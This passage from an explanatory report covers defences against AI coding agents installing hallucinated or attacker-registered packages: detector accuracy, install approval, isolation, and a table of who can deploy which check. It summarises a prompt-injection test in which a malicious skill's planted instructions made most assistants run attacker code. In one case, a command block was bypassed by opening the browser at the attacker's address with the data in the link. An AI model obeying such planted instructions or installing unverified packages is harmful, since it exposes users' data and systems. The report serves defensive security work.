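| Share of flags that were correct | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Share of false names found | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The "correct" answers in this test came from a PyPI lookup, so any package that existed counted as genuine, and a plain lookup would have scored perfectly by definition. The ten extra flags all counted as errors, although they concerned two recently registered packages with no named author, the kind the second stage is meant to find. The detector gave these packages a 30% chance of being a problem, a figure the researchers chose by judgement, not from data on real attacks.

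False alarms should be rare in ordinary work. In 1,134 answers to standard programming tasks, none of the models invented a package after the researchers accounted for common import names. Those tasks mostly call for well-known libraries, which may explain why the rate was lower than Churilov's. All the flags came from prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries.

Raj and Sahu's classifier looks for similar signs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of false packages found, ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across seven models. Each test included only 2 to 12 false packages, so the true performance could be quite different. A simple rule that accepted any package with a listed maintainer or a link to GitHub did just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 compared with the classifier's 0.98.

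Such a rule takes few resources to run, but attackers can fake the details it relies on. They can also pass an age check by registering the package 180 days before using it. Honest developers may have more trouble passing than attackers do. Raj and Sahu warn that their classifier will flag genuine new packages for months, because new packages show few signs of an established project. Both detectors are therefore better suited to selecting packages for review than to blocking them automatically.

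### Approval before an agent installs

An agent can ask for permission before it adds a package, which would protect a user who takes the time to investigate. But the usual prompt helps very little. npx shows the package's name and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen points out that nothing in the message distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool, and expects most people to press "y".

A more useful prompt would include the package's age, its publisher and a link to its source code. The reviewer could then check whether the tool's official documentation gives the same install name. This check would also catch a harmless but incorrect package, such as `tabula` in place of `tabula-py`.

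Spira and colleagues doubt that human approval is practical, since people use agents to avoid supervising every action. However, a project needs a new package far less often than an agent runs a command. An employer could let the agent reinstall anything in the lockfile and require approval only for additions, so reviewers would see fewer prompts and have more time to consider each one.

Letting an agent approve its own installations is a much weaker check, because assistants in the audit described earlier rarely looked for evidence of a package's origin. Careful inspection can still help. In Spira and colleagues' tests with a malicious skill, GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully read the accompanying scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. The attacker's code took control of the terminal in 4 of 10 trials with that model and in all 10 with every other combination of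 assistant and model.

### Isolated environments

Isolation limits what a malicious package can do if every other check fails. The agent works in a container or virtual machine, which has its own files and restricted access to the rest of the computer. If that environment contains no passwords or company data and can connect only to a few approved addresses, malware has little to steal and few places to send it.

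Partial isolation may not be enough. In Spira and colleagues' tests, one assistant blocked the command that the planted instructions used to send data out. The attack got around the block by opening the user's browser at the attacker's address, with the data in the link. A network rule covering every program would have been more effective than blocking one command.

The protection also ends when the code leaves the isolated environment. If the project still depends on `PLACEHOLDER-NAME`, the malware will run on colleagues' computers or the company's servers, where it may have access to data that wasn't in the container. So someone has to review new dependencies before merging the agent's work.

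### Who can act

The most demanding case is one in which the model writes a false name and an attacker has already registered it. The checks differ greatly in how well they handle this:

| Check | Who can set it up | What happens if the malicious package already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Anyone | It accepts the package |
| Waiting period | User, employer or registry | It blocks the package only while it is new |
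| Approved list | Employer | It blocks the package unless somebody has approved it |
| Lockfile | User or employer | It keeps the package out of existing builds, but not out of a new installation |
| Blocked name | Registry | It is too late, unless the registry removes the package |
| Malware scanner | Registry, employer or user | It blocks the package if it recognises the malware |
| Name detector | Employer or toolmaker | It may flag the package, depending on the details the attacker supplied |
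| Approval | User or employer | It works if the person investigates |
| Isolation | User or employer | The package runs but can do less damage |

Of these checks, an approved list is the best at preventing installation, and isolation gives the best protection if prevention fails. Both take more work than changing a setting. Suppose the team in the earlier example adopted an approved list that stopped 90% of the malicious packages it would otherwise have installed. In the high case, the expected number installed would fall from 1.7 to 0.17, about the same as with the 88% model-level fix. With both the list and the model-level fix, it would be about 0.02, assuming they fail independently.

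Besides retraining their models, developers that also make coding agents can build in a registry lookup, require a search before a download and ask for approval when a project gains a new package. It is less clear whether they see these checks as their responsibility. When Spira and colleagues reported the repository attack, Google opened an internal bug report and the coding assistant Cline said it would consider warnings. Anthropic and Cursor replied that the problem fell outside their reward programmes for security reports. GitHub said that the attack was not a vulnerability in its platform, because anyone may create a repository under an available name. The companies may have made changes later, but users remained exposed in the meantime.

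Individual developers usually have no list of approved packages or security staff. Their most practical protection is to run the agent in a container without passwords, turn on a waiting period of at least a week, and get the install name of any unfamiliar package from the project's own website. npm users can also upgrade to version 12 to block install scripts. For someone using an older local model, these steps may be the only protection, since no company is likely to retrain the model.
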